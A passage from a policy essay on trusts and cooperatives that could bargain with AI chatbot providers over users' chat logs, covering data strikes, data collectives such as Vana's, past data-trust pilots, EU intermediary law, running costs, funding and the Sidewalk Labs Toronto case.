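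Bergemann and colleagues also found that when consumers are alike, the intermediary makes more money by anonymising the data. The producer then learns about the market as a whole, and the intermediary doesn't have to pay consumers for personal exposure. A provider that removes names from chat logs may therefore be acting in its own interest, so a trustee shouldn't count anonymisation as a concession.

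### What a withdrawal would cost the provider

Besides asking for a better price, a trustee can threaten to withhold conversations. *Data Leverage* (2020) uses the term "data strike" for people withholding or deleting data so that an organisation has less to train and run its technology on. By then, groups had boycotted Facebook and Uber, and researchers had simulated data strikes. *Data Leverage* suggests predicting a strike's effect from learning curves, which show how a model's error falls as training data grows.

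These curves flatten as the data grows. If the error falls in proportion to n to the power −b, where n is the amount of data, then losing a share f of the data multiplies the error by (1 − f) to the power −b. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured b at about 0.095 for language models with plenty of computing power but limited text. The table rounds this to 0.1 and compares the damage with what the provider would lose if the same people refused all advertising. The first row represents the trust's 100,000 members, about one in 8,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

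| Share of users who withdraw | Increase in the model's error | Advertising revenue lost, if they are typical users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0125% | 0.001% | 0.0125% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 7% | 50% |
| 90% | 26% | 90% |

Refusing advertising puts much more pressure on a provider than refusing training, because each person who refuses advertisements removes their full share of advertising revenue, while another user's conversations can largely replace a refused log. A trust with about a million members might persuade a provider to discuss advertising terms, but it would have little to bargain with over training. Paying subscribers whose plans already have no advertisements would add nothing to the pressure over advertising.

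Even the small figures for training are probably too high. OpenAI used only a subset of users' conversations to train the models that the Canadian regulators examined. Suppose a provider fine-tunes on one conversation in a hundred. If half its users went on strike, it could use one in fifty of the remaining conversations and have as much data as before. The strike would affect training only if it left too few conversations to choose from.

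*Data Leverage* points out that because a strike doesn't change existing models, its force depends on rules that make companies retrain or delete their models regularly. Without such rules, the provider could wait to see how long the members held out. Most members would lose little by striking, since they could keep using the chatbot with training switched off, but that would also make the strike easy for the provider to ignore.

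### When a small group matters more

The effect varies widely between subjects, which these averages don't show. If a trust withdrew 90% of the conversations about one rare disease, a provider with no other source could make about a quarter more error on that disease, while its overall performance hardly changed.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) tested something similar with website owners who had told AI companies not to collect their pages. It compared models trained with and without those pages, all with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. As of January 2025, respecting the refusals made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but leaving out the major publishers' material made them worse in specialised fields such as biomedical research. The result concerns published text, and many private conversations add little expert knowledge. A patient's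 question about a blood test, for example, mostly shows what the patient doesn't know. The result would apply better to conversations in which doctors or engineers correct a chatbot's mistakes.

Conversations that show a user in danger are also rare, and a provider needs examples of them to build the detection software that the trust's members voted to allow. But 100,000 members would produce only about one in 8,000 of those conversations too, so the provider would not depend on the trust the way researchers depended on the families in PXE International for blood samples.

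A provider might need the members' permission, however. The GDPR generally requires explicit consent for using health data, so a European trust could offer well-informed consent from thousands of people, which the provider can't get from users who have said nothing. If the law made training opt-in for everyone, as Quebec's regulator wants, permission to use ordinary conversations would be scarce too. The provider could still approach users one by one, and each would have less reason to hold out as others agreed. An opt-in rule would therefore give a trust something to sell, but the trust would still need enough members to get good terms.

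*Data Cooperatives* (2025) distinguishes data unions, which mainly negotiate with outsiders for money, privacy or portability, from data cooperatives, which mainly govern how members use their shared data. A chat-log trust would need to do both, because the trustee can't negotiate for members without knowing which uses they would accept.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes extending collective bargaining to many kinds of information, from scientific data to user records from AI chatbots. As a first step, it proposes that people in fields such as journalism and research form joint ventures across their industries. Journalists can withhold their next article until a company pays for it, but chatbot users have less control over supply because they produce a log every time they ask for help. Competition law could also be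 an obstacle, since it generally restricts price-fixing among independent sellers.

### Steering a model instead of starving it

Some researchers have studied whether users can change a model by altering the data they supply, a strategy called algorithmic collective action. The members of a group agree on a pattern and add it to their data, and the company trains on that data mixed with everyone else's. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) defines a group's size as its share of all the users whose data the company trains on.

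A small share of the data can be enough for a narrow goal. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) simulated fans who promoted a song by reordering their playlists. The system recommended the song more often, while its overall performance barely changed. This probably worked because the fans targeted a pattern that few other users' data contradicted. The proposal to plant secret signatures in training data relied on the same reasoning.

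Discipline can matter more than group size. *Sync or Sink* (2025) reports experiments in which a group making up 0.25% of the data, with 10% of its contributions garbled, did better than a group twice as large with 40% garbled. For ChatGPT, 0.25% of 800 million weekly users is two million people, twenty times the size of our trust. Groups also interfere with one another. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) studies several groups trying to influence the same classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Its method lets each group estimate its likely success with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and plans.

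Steering would be an odd strategy for a data trust. Members would have to let the provider train on their conversations, which is what many of them joined the trust to prevent. They would also have to write messages in a style meant to influence the model, which the provider's filters might detect and remove. If they succeeded, the model would change for every user, including people who had never heard of the trust. The playlist campaign hardly harmed the recommender, so it also gave the company little reason to negotiate. Steering might help a group correct a specific fault, such as bad answers about its disease, but it wouldn't stop the provider from using its members' logs.

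### What Spotify users got for their data

People can pool and sell the copies of their data that they have a right to obtain, instead of pressing the company that has the originals. The Vana platform was built for this. Its best-documented sale involved people's Spotify listening histories.

Vana runs what it calls Data Collectives. Each is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) whose members hold digital tokens and vote through software that records the results on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. In an earlier project, more than 140,000 people contributed their Reddit data to train a model that writes Reddit posts, according to Winn. Reddit had agreed in February 2024 to let Google train on its users' posts for $60 million, without the users taking part in the talks.

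The Spotify collective, Unwrapped, sold its first dataset in June 2025 to Solo AI, a company that makes AI-generated music. Gizmodo's *Spotify Would Prefer You Didn’t Sell Your Own Data for Profit* reports that more than 18,000 people had joined and more than 10,000 voted, 99.5% of them in favour. Solo AI paid $55,000 for data on members' artist preferences. Each person received about $5 in cryptocurrency, which suggests that the money was split among roughly as many people as voted, since an equal split among all 18,000 would have given each about $3.

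The turnout was impressive, but people who upload their data to a project that promises to sell it are bound to favour a sale, so the vote is weak evidence of what ordinary users would accept. In Mackenzie's Mission, only about a third of those who set data-sharing choices would let commercial organisations use their data.

Spotify told Unwrapped's developers that they had broken its rules. They had collected the data through its programming interface, and Spotify's terms forbid developers to gather and sell user data that way or to use Spotify content for AI. Spotify added that users may get a copy of their own data and use it as they wish. Newman (2025), in *Spotify's Wrapped feature reveals more about your listening habits*, reports that by December 2025 Unwrapped's website said the service was no longer available. Users can still download their data by hand, but a collective that relies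 on these downloads gets occasional files instead of a steady supply.

Spotify went on using the listening histories as before, even though members had sold a copy of their preferences to another company. Newman describes Spotify expanding its automated advertising sales and promising to help advertisers reach people by "moods, mindsets and moments". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objects to such sales because a small payment for intimate details does nothing to correct the imbalance of power between users and the companies that profit from watching them. The Unwrapped case supports this criticism.

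### The ChatGPT Data Collective

A similar body for chat logs, the ChatGPT Data Collective, opened on 2 July 2025. SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT Data Collective launches to give users control* (2025) reports that people joined by uploading their exported ChatGPT archive, which included full conversations, feedback on answers, and details such as subscription level. Members would receive tokens called $GPT based on the amount and quality of their data, and would use them to vote on who could use the pool and for what.

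Vana's *Everyone's Talking About Data Collectives. Here's How to Get Involved* (2025), published the same day, offered points that would determine each person's share of "a future $GPT token". It said that the earliest contributors would get the most and that more "meaningful" data would earn more points.

Vana's documentation explains how a ChatGPT collective on its network decides whether an upload is genuine. The steps in Vana's *ChatGPT DataDAO Example* are:

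1. The user asks OpenAI for an export and receives an email with a download link.
2. She uploads both the file and the link in encrypted form, so that only a validator, a computer that checks contributions for the collective, can read them.
3. The validator downloads the file again from OpenAI's link and checks that the two copies match.
4. A language model, such as one of OpenAI's, reads sample conversations and scores them for coherence and relevance.
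5. The validator reduces the file to a numerical fingerprint and rejects it if it closely resembles one already in the pool.

These checks are well suited to keeping out forgeries and repeat uploads, and a trust that collected exported copies would need something like them. But the validator has to decrypt an entire chat history to run them, which exposes it to theft, as it would be in any trust that held copies. The reward for quality also means that the pregnant woman earns more by including long, coherent conversations, such as the one about her partner's drinking, while the partner gets neither a vote nor a payment.

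Vana's figures cover its whole network, so the number of people who joined the ChatGPT collective is unclear. Axios' *New wallet app lets users store their own training data* (2025) gives the company's estimate that more than a million people had contributed data of some kind by September 2025, with typical payouts of a few dollars. That month Vana launched Playground, a catalogue that listed ChatGPT interaction logs for sale. Vana named no buyer in the announcement and said that collectives would be able to approve buyers' queries directly in a later version.

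Vana's *Data Collectives*, a directory from August 2025, included the ChatGPT and Spotify groups. By October 2026 neither appeared among the apps on Vana's website, although the Reddit group did. The ChatGPT collective may still exist, but Vana no longer promotes it there. Vana, which says it has 1.5 million users, now puts more emphasis on moving an individual's data between services. A person can let an app read particular records for a stated purpose and period, and can withdraw that permission later, with each step recorded. This resembles dynamic consent and works better than a one-off sale for someone who wants to keep track of copies of her data, but the permissions don't apply to the original records OpenAI holds.

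A rival company, Gata, paid people to contribute their ChatGPT conversations. In August 2025 it announced a dataset of 2.24 million conversations from more than 15,000 users, according to ChainCatcher's *Gata releases a large-scale global real user ChatGPT dialogue dataset* (2025), a cryptocurrency news report that relies on the company's count. That is about 150 conversations per person, enough for useful research but a tiny fraction of what OpenAI has.

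### Votes that people can buy

The amount of data people contribute is a poor measure of how much they have at stake. Someone who has uploaded one conversation about an abortion may have more to lose than someone who has uploaded a thousand about spreadsheets. This weakens one possible argument for token-weighted voting, that people who contribute more data have more at stake.

Members can also trade their tokens. According to Vana Foundation's *Spotify Users Vote to Sell Their Data*, the Unwrapped tokens carried voting rights and could be used to grant access to the dataset, and the foundation's managing director praised tokens of this type for turning private data into "a publicly tradable asset". A member could therefore sell her vote to a company that wanted the pooled conversations, while her own conversations stayed in the pool.

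An advertiser might not need many votes to get its way. Suppose our 100,000 members hold ten tokens each and vote on whether to sell their chat logs to an advertiser. If the advertiser has bought 2% of all the tokens and votes them in favor, while 10% of the remaining tokens are voted and 60% of those are against, the sale passes by 59,200 votes to 58,800. At $5.50 a member, the price that Solo AI's payment implies, the advertiser's tokens would cost $11,000, though the price might rise once holders noticed someone buying.

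Giving each member one non-transferable vote prevents an advertiser from buying control of the logs. To get the same control, the advertiser would have to recruit about 2,000 real people who could all pass the identity checks. A trust could also use tokens only to divide income and keep voting separate, which would still reward people for contributing without letting anyone buy control.

### A second copy leaves the first in use

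Neither kind of vote would affect the provider. A vote against a use applies only to companies that come to the collective for data, and the woman's ChatGPT settings for training and advertising stay as they were. Someone who joins to control how OpenAI uses her chats ends up having to worry about the collective's records as well as OpenAI's.

The copy is also a weak product because the seller can't offer exclusive access. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (2024) models several platforms that have data about the same user and sell it to the same buyer. What one platform reveals makes the next platform's data less valuable, so competition lowers their prices and the buyer gains. If a user uploads her ChatGPT archive to both Vana and Gata, the two pools compete in the same way, and any other company she has given a copy to could undercut them.

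Pooled copies might put some pressure on a provider if a competitor got them. At Gata's average, 100,000 members would supply about 15 million conversations, which could be valuable to a small developer with few users of its own. A large provider would have little to fear until that developer became a serious rival. The members would also have given their most private conversations to a second AI company in the hope of influencing the first, and the trust would have to negotiate the same protections again. On the terms Spotify's users got, the members would share a single payment of about $550,000.

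## What trusts and cooperatives cost and how long they have lasted

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that a data intermediary has fixed costs of about €250,000 a year. At that rate, a one-off payment of $550,000 would keep a small trust running for about two years if its members took none of it. But the trustee's work would continue, because people keep joining, providers keep changing their settings, and someone has to keep checking which advertisements members see. A trust therefore needs a regular income, and few of the trusts and cooperatives that people have tried to build found one that lasted.

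### Six pilots and no pooled rights

The Open Data Institute (ODI) ran three data trust pilots between December 2018 and March 2019 with UK government funding. It defined a data trust as a "legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". This definition doesn't require trust law or individual members.

The wildlife pilot, with the conservation technology network WILDLABS, looked at video and sound recorded in the wild. Academics collect the recordings for research, and developers want to use them to build tools against the illegal wildlife trade. The ODI thought that trustees with binding legal duties could help when interests conflict like this. The food waste pilot, with the non-profit WRAP, examined how companies in a supply chain could share information about what they throw away.

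The Greenwich pilot, with the London borough and the Greater London Authority, covered parking spaces and charging points for electric cars, and energy use in social housing with shared heating systems. The first part would have used commercially sensitive information from charging companies and car clubs. The second involved more private information, since heating records can show when a tenant is at home. Involve's *Could "data trusts" increase trust in data?* describes how the public participation charity asked some Londoners about their hopes and fears for a trust that collected heat sensor readings from homes.

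The Data Trusts Initiative funded the next three pilots, starting in 2022. The initiative came closer to the idea that Delacroix and Lawrence had proposed, and Delacroix worked on it. A donation from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported it, according to ML@CL, a machine learning group in Cambridge. The pilots concerned the fishing town of Brixham in Devon, a study tracking Scottish children from before birth, and patients' records at general practices in England.

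| Pilot | What a trust would have covered | Whose data it was | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, 2018–19 | Video and sound from the wild | Researchers and conservation groups | UK Office for AI |
| Food waste, 2018–19 | Waste in the supply chain | Food businesses | UK Office for AI |
| Greenwich, 2018–19 | Parking, car charging and communal heating | Companies, public bodies and, for heating, tenants | Innovate UK |
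| Brixham, from 2022 | Information about the town | Residents and local organisations | Data Trusts Initiative |
| Born in Scotland, from 2022 | Health data from pregnancy onwards | Mothers and children | Data Trusts Initiative |
| General practice, from 2022 | Medical records | Patients | Data Trusts Initiative |

The general practice pilot is the most relevant to chat logs. In 2021 the health service planned to collect patients' records from every practice in England, but the government paused the plan after more than a million people opted out. The pilot then asked patients in focus groups what they thought of a trust. A trust would have had something to offer, because patients' refusals kept their records out of the new collection. By contrast, an AI provider already has its users' conversations.

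None of the six pilots appears to have got as far as a trustee exercising individuals' data rights on their behalf. The ODI's three pilots did not try to, and ran for about three months to produce designs and recommendations. When the ODI published its findings, WILDLABS was still looking for money to set up the trust it had helped to design, and none of the three appears to have become a working trust since. The pilots are therefore weak evidence about whether a trust can control anything, but better evidence about how hard it is to start one.

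One reason is that each trust needs its own legal work. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that advised on two of the ODI's pilots, found that each needed its own structure and rules. Because UK trust law did not seem to fit, the ODI wanted more work on corporate forms and template agreements. In a separate design for a food data trust, the Food Standards Agency suggested starting with a contract between the parties or a company limited by guarantee, a form common among British non-profits. UK Biobank has a similar structure. According to the Data Trusts Initiative, it is a limited company and a registered charity whose board members act as charity trustees.

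A chat-log trust could copy that structure and write the fiduciary duty into its constitution and mandates. This would be cheaper than testing in court whether data rights can be held in trust. The running costs are unclear. The ODI said in 2019 that the effort of building and operating a trust was difficult to estimate, according to UKAuthority.

The pilots' purpose also matters for funding, because the government wanted trusts that would increase data sharing. London Economics' *Independent assessment of the Open Data Institute's work on data trusts* (2019) describes the case for government support in terms of productivity and AI development. A trust whose members mostly refuse to share their data would be asking for public money to do nearly the opposite. Its supporters would have to argue that privacy is worth paying for even when it leads to no new product or research.

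### Cooperatives that closed and cooperatives that lasted

Cooperatives and member-run companies have got further than trusts because they collected data from real people. All those below that handled individuals' health or work data relied on copies or on data that members recorded themselves, and none could control what a large platform did with the original data.

| Body | What people pooled | Main income | What happened |
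|---|---|---|---|
| MIDATA, Switzerland, 2015 | Health data, in personal accounts | Fees from research projects | Still hosting studies in the 2020s |
| Salus Coop, Spain, 2017 | Health data for research | Mostly grants and projects | Stayed small |
| Driver's Seat, United States, 2019 | Gig drivers' trips and earnings | Grants and sales of analysis to public agencies | Closed after a few years |
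| LunaDNA, United States, 2018 | DNA and health data | Investors, with research income to follow | Closed by early 2024 |
| JoinData, Netherlands, 2017 | Permissions to use farm data | The farming businesses that use it | Became an established service |
| American milk recording, 1905 | Milk yields and butterfat, cow by cow | Fees from farmers | Its successors still operate |

**MIDATA.** Scientists in Zurich and Bern set up MIDATA as a non-profit cooperative. People keep copies of their health data in an account and decide study by study whether to share it, much as in dynamic consent. They are not paid. In 2018 thousands of people used an app on the platform to record their pollen allergies for a study. Account holders can use MIDATA without joining the cooperative, so not everyone whose data it holds can vote.

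**Salus Coop**, a cooperative in Barcelona, wrote a standard licence for people who wanted to donate health data. It required researchers to accept conditions, including sharing their results openly. A licence like this costs little to write and anyone can reuse it, but it brings in no money and binds only the researchers who request the data.

Driver's Seat was a cooperative whose app recorded trips by drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft and showed them what they really earned per hour. It hoped to earn money by selling analysis to cities and transport agencies. Cities need to know where cars for hire are driving, but an agency buys such a study only once or occasionally, while the app needs repairs every time a platform changes its own app.

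LunaDNA gave people shares in the company in return for their data. It valued the shares at $21 for a whole genome and $3.50 for the results of a common consumer DNA test. The US securities regulator cleared the arrangement in December 2018. Members were to receive dividends once researchers paid for access, and venture investors financed the company in the meantime. Profits never amounted to much, and the company closed about five years after the clearance.

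The two farming bodies lasted longer. In 1905 dairy farmers in Newaygo County, Michigan, formed the first American cow-testing association. They paid a tester to visit each farm, weigh every cow's milk and measure its fat. Each farmer learned at once which cows were losing him money. The pooled records were a by-product, which government scientists later used to work out which bulls produced the best milkers. The arrangement has survived for more than a century because every farmer would have wanted his own results even if nobody else had joined.

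JoinData is closer to a data trust. Dutch agricultural cooperatives and companies created it so that farmers could permit or stop each flow of data, such as from a milking robot to a feed supplier. It doesn't store the data, and farmers pay nothing. The businesses pay because they need a reliable way to exchange data with thousands of farms. They also hold much of the data, and several helped found JoinData, so a farmer's refusal takes effect in their systems. A chat-log trust would start without this kind of agreement with AI providers.

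A trust for chat logs should therefore probably offer members something useful from the first day, as the cow testers did. It could list every provider's training and advertising settings, alert members when one changes, and let them request their archives from several companies in one place. These services would be useful with 500 members, though the trust would need far more to have bargaining power.

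The survival rate of such bodies is unknown. Catalogues of the field, including the 110 initiatives that researchers with the Mozilla Foundation collected, record what exists at one moment and don't follow each body until it closes. A cooperative that fails often lets its website lapse, so lists compiled from websites and press coverage tend to miss failures. Six examples chosen because people wrote about them can't be used to estimate a survival rate.

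### Why so few intermediaries registered in Europe

The EU's Data Governance Act, adopted in 2022 when few data intermediaries existed, requires anyone offering a "data intermediation service" to notify a national authority and to stay neutral between the people who supply data and those who use it. The European Commission expected 100 to 150 providers, but only 27 had registered by November 2025. The register is also open to services that help companies exchange industrial data, so the number that represent individuals is probably smaller.

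National governments are partly to blame. In May 2024 the Commission began legal proceedings against 18 of the 27 member states because they had not told it which authority would supervise intermediaries, and six still had not done so in November 2025. Services in those countries had nowhere to register. However, the Commission also says that the market is still immature, customer awareness is low, and services struggle to find a business model.

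The neutrality rules are part of why intermediaries struggle. An intermediary may connect people with those who want their data, charge for the connection, and offer extras that make the exchange easier, such as anonymisation. It may not use the data for its own purposes, and it must run the service through a separate legal entity. Services told the Commission that they accepted neutrality as essential to users' trust, but that the limits on enriching data and analysing it across sectors hurt their commercial prospects.

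If a hospital group wanted to know how pregnant women describe their symptoms to chatbots, a chat-log trust holding archives from its 100,000 members would be allowed to charge the group's researchers for access. It probably would not be allowed to combine the conversations with health statistics, write its own analysis and sell it to ten hospital groups, although that would bring in more money. The restriction is useful because a trust that depended on selling its own analysis would gain from every extra use it permitted, and members would have reason to doubt that it would refuse requests when it should.

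A trust that only sent objections to providers might fall outside these rules. The Act covers services that set up commercial relationships for data sharing, and intermediaries have asked the Commission to clarify what "commercial" means. A trust outside the rules would also lack the official label, which might help persuade a provider to accept 100,000 mandates from an organisation it has never heard of.

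### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend or repeal several EU digital laws. It would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a lighter version of its rules on intermediaries into the Data Act. Intermediaries would no longer have to register or have a separate legal entity, but only registered ones could use the EU label.

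The Commission calculates that a separate entity costs about €40,000 a year in extra overheads and €2,125 to set up. It divides the sum by €250,000 in fixed costs and concludes that its proposal would cut these costs by 17%. It predicts that this would attract between 21 and 36 new providers.

This forecast is too high. The Commission starts from 150 providers, the top of an estimated range, but only 27 registered. The same percentage growth from 27 gives four to six new providers. The €40,000 assumes a company with 50 employees and includes €15,000 for their payslips, whereas the €250,000 budget pays for two and a half members of staff. The 17% counts the one-off set-up cost as if it recurred every year.

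More importantly, the change would save a data trust almost nothing, because a trust that does nothing else has no other business to separate itself from. The savings would go to companies that want to add data intermediation to what they already sell, such as the mid-sized firm that told the Commission that splitting off its service would cost more than €1 million. In *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* (2026), EDRi, the European network of digital rights groups, fears that large companies will take over the role of intermediary while keeping their conflicts of interest, and that smaller bodies will lose the benefit of a label backed by enforceable duties.

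The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would weaken the barrier between an intermediary and its other services to functional separation, so a single company could run both if it kept them apart internally. According to the draft, the present rules are too strict for services to cover their costs. The draft would also let public bodies fund intermediaries that are legally separate entities. For a chat-log trust, permission to receive public funding could be worth more than the whole saving on overheads.

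Some members of the Parliament want stricter rules. A draft opinion from the legal affairs committee (JURI Committee, 2026) would strengthen the safeguards on transparency, security, accountability and secondary uses of data. In late June the civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report with new rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

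The bill had not become law by December 2026. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The two institutions can start negotiating only after that. National leaders had asked in March for agreement on all the pending omnibus bills by the end of 2026, a deadline this one will miss. The Data Governance Act therefore still applies, and anyone founding a trust now has to plan for both the current rules and the proposed ones.

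Other parts of the bill could affect a trust's income more than the chapter on intermediaries. Under the Council's position, companies with a legitimate interest could train AI on personal data without consent, though people would keep a right to object. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council would also allow some use of sensitive data in AI training under new safeguards. A trustee could still object on members' behalf. But well-informed consent for health conversations is one of the few things a European trust could sell to a provider, and it would lose value if the provider no longer needed it.

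### What each member would cost

The Commission's €250,000 covers two administrators and a half-time compliance officer (€150,000), servers and security (€40,000), the gradual write-off of set-up costs (€20,000), an office (€15,000), software support (€15,000), and training, travel and equipment (€10,000). The total is the same however many people join, so the annual cost per member is €25 with 10,000 members and 25 cents with a million.

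Other costs grow with the membership. The earlier estimate for a cooperative provider was that sending a request or an objection takes one minute of staff time per member, which comes to about 56 cents at the Commission's average labour cost of €33.50 an hour. In a trust with a million members, one minute per member would cost more than twice the total fixed costs.

The table adds the two. It also estimates the cost of a trust that holds exported copies of its members' logs. This estimate assumes three more staff, at the Commission's figure of €60,000 each, to handle security, manage the archives and check what researchers take out.

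| Yearly cost per member | 10,000 members | 100,000 members | 1,000,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | €25.00 | €2.50 | €0.25 |
| One minute of staff time each | €0.56 | €0.56 | €0.56 |
| **Trust that only exercises rights** | **€25.56** | **€3.06** | **€0.81** |
| Three more staff to hold copies | €18.00 | €1.80 | €0.18 |
| **Trust that also holds copies** | **€43.56** | **€4.86** | **€0.99** |

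These are minimum figures. The budget leaves out recruiting members, paying trustees and hiring lawyers, and one serious dispute with a provider could use up a year's money. One ten-minute phone call a year from a member adds €5.58 to that member's annual cost. Three extra staff would also be too few for a million archives of private conversations. Still, the table gives the right order of magnitude, and it shows that a trust becomes affordable at around 100,000 members.

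Selling pooled data would not have covered these costs. Unwrapped sold Spotify data for $55,000, about €48,000 at the exchange rate of the time, which would pay the Commission's fixed costs for ten weeks. A trust of 10,000 people that only exercised rights would cost each member about $25 a year, five times the one-time $5 that each Unwrapped seller received.

The price per person would fall as the pool grew, because extra records add less and less, so a trust with a million members could not count on €5 from each, even though it would need only 81 cents. To cover its costs from sales on the Spotify scale, it would need about seventeen of them every year, with nothing left for the members. A trust that has something to sell to researchers must also pay to guard it, so it cannot be the cheapest kind.

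Access fees for research look a little better than selling the data outright, because the trust keeps the data and can charge again. If a university project paid €5,000 a year, a trust that held copies of 100,000 members' data would need nearly 100 projects at a time to cover its annual costs of €486,000. UK Biobank has thousands of projects because researchers can get its data nowhere else, but it still depends on its main funders.

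### Who could pay

**Members' fees** have the advantage of coming from the people the trust serves, but they cover its costs only if enough people join. A trust that only exercises rights would need about 22,000 members paying €12 a year, about 56,000 paying €5, or about 570,000 paying €1.

Getting 22,000 people to pay €12 would be difficult. The providers' opt-outs are free, and a member who pays for a chatbot subscription may already see no advertisements. Few people act even when it costs nothing, as the Australian consent website showed. A fee would also put off people on low incomes, who were among the more reluctant to share their data in the biobank surveys and might have the most use for a trustee. Unions, patients' groups or consumer associations could solve part of this problem by including the service in their members' existing subscriptions, which would also save the trust most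 of the cost of recruiting.

**Grants** are suited to starting a trust, and they paid for all six pilots, which nothing else would have funded. But foundations usually fund new projects, and a trust is most useful after it is no longer new. WILDLABS was looking for another funder as soon as its first funding ended. If a trust holding exported logs ran out of money, it would also have to delete the archives or hand them over when it could least afford to do so properly. A trust that accepts a grant should set aside money on the first day to cover the cost of closing.

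**Public funding** could last longer. The ODI suggested in 2019 that governments or foundations might fund data trusts for particular problems, such as understanding the impact of online advertising. A trust that tests whether chatbots use health conversations to choose advertisements would fit that example well. Its results would also help people outside the trust, so it is reasonable for taxpayers to fund the testing, but not bargaining for members' private gain.

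Some users, including several of the American women interviewed about reproductive health, suspect that their chats could reach the government. A state-funded trust that held copies of their chats would struggle to recruit these users, however careful its rules. Public funding is easier to justify for a trust that sends objections and runs tests but holds no logs.

**A levy on providers** would make the companies whose use of the logs creates the need for a trust pay for it. Organisations that handle personal data in Britain already pay a yearly fee that funds the Information Commissioner's Office, and data brokers pay fees that fund California's deletion platform. The sums would be small. One cent a year per user would raise €1 million for every 100 million users, enough for the fixed costs of four trusts.

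The levy is hard to divide fairly among trusts. If each trust got the same amount, people would found trusts just to collect it. If payment depended on the number of members, trusts would sign up people who barely knew they had joined, as comparison websites and energy suppliers have sometimes done with customers. A regulator could pay a basic amount to any trust with more than, say, 10,000 members, add a little for each further member, and ask a random sample of members every year whether they know what the trust does for them. The levy should go through the regulator in any case, since a trust paid directly by a provider would have to worry about losing the money.

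Only a legislature could impose a levy, and the Digital Omnibus would not. Until a legislature does, a new chat-log trust would probably have to start with a grant. Its fixed costs for three years would be €750,000, about fifteen times what Solo AI paid for the Spotify data. By the end of the third year, the trust would need its 22,000 members paying €12 a year each, or a public body willing to take over.

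## How trustees stay loyal, and how institutions have been captured

Whoever founds a trust, pays for it or buys it gains some influence over what it decides. An institution is captured when it comes to serve its funders, managers or customers instead of its members. This can happen without a bribe. A trustee who knows that next year's budget depends on a provider may stop raising awkward complaints.

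The main legal protection against disloyal trustees is their fiduciary duty, but someone has to notice disloyalty and sue, and Duncan expects both to take a lot of time and money. If a trustee quietly agreed to weak terms with a provider, each member would lose too little to justify a lawsuit. The duty is also harder to apply when members want different things. Some members of a chat-log trust would want payment and others would want their logs kept private, and a trustee could face complaints from both groups.

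A trust therefore also needs independently appointed trustees, limits on sale, funding fixed in advance, a public regulator, and members with the power to recall trustees and the right to leave with their data. Several institutions have tested these safeguards, usually by lacking one.

### A sponsor that designs the trust

In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a non-profit corporation that three levels of government had created to develop the city's port lands, chose Sidewalk Labs to plan a 12-acre district called Quayside. Sidewalk Labs, which belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet, proposed a neighbourhood full of sensors, and many people in Toronto objected to the surveillance.

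Scassa (2020), in *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing*, traces how the company responded. Its July 2018 agreement with Waterfront Toronto mentioned a data trust but gave little detail. By October the company was calling it a "civic data trust", and in June 2019 its master plan proposed an Urban Data Trust covering 190 acres. Scassa was involved in the project as a member of Waterfront Toronto's digital advisory panel, but the company's own documents support her account.

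Under the plan, any organisation that wanted to collect data from the district's streets or buildings would first explain its purpose and the risks. The trust would approve or refuse the request and sign a contract with each successful applicant. It could then audit the applicant, sue for breaches and perhaps remove sensors. Applicants' fees would cover its costs. On paper, the trust had all four powers that control requires.

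The proposed trust's weaknesses were in who would run it and what it would cover. Sidewalk Labs' *Digital Innovation*, a chapter of the plan, gave the community one of five board seats, with the others going to an expert, the public sector, academia and business. The chapter also stated that the body was not a trust in the legal sense, so residents could not have sued its board for disloyalty as a legal trust's beneficiaries can. In *Sidewalk Labs' Proposal* (2019), a letter to Waterfront Toronto, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario warned that nobody independent would review the trust's decisions at first. People affected by a decision might have no remedy, because they would not be parties to the contracts.

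Sidewalk Labs's proposed trust would have governed "urban data", which sensors collect in physical places, but not "transaction data", which people provide through apps and websites. Sidewalk Labs argued that privacy law already required consent for transaction data and that such data had no tie to a particular district. The commissioner replied that a travel app could build a complete picture of someone's movements without any review by the trust. Chatbot conversations would also have fallen outside the trust. By limiting the trust's scope, Sidewalk Labs kept the most intimate data out of the trustees' hands without needing to control their votes.

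Sidewalk Labs did consult widely, and its draft guidelines required explicit consent before anyone sold personal data or used it for advertising. But its own adviser Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, objected. She wanted every company in the district to strip identifying details from data as soon as they collected it, and Sidewalk Labs would promise this only for its own technology. In Toronto Life's *De-identifying data at the source is the only way Sidewalk can work*, she recalls that the disagreement began when the company decided to create the trust.

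Waterfront Toronto had its own safeguard, which let either side abandon the project if the two had not settled their main disputes by 31 October 2019. In September its advisory panel recommended moving the design of data governance to public bodies, according to Waterfront Toronto's *DSAP Preliminary Commentary* (2019). Sidewalk Labs agreed to drop the trust and the term "urban data" in Waterfront Toronto's *Plan Development Agreement Threshold Issues* (2019), a letter dated two days before the deadline. Sidewalk Labs withdrew from the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

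The trust never operated, so nobody knows how its board would have behaved. A public body was able to stop it because the company wanted public land, but chatbot providers don't need anything comparable from a city.

### A change of owner

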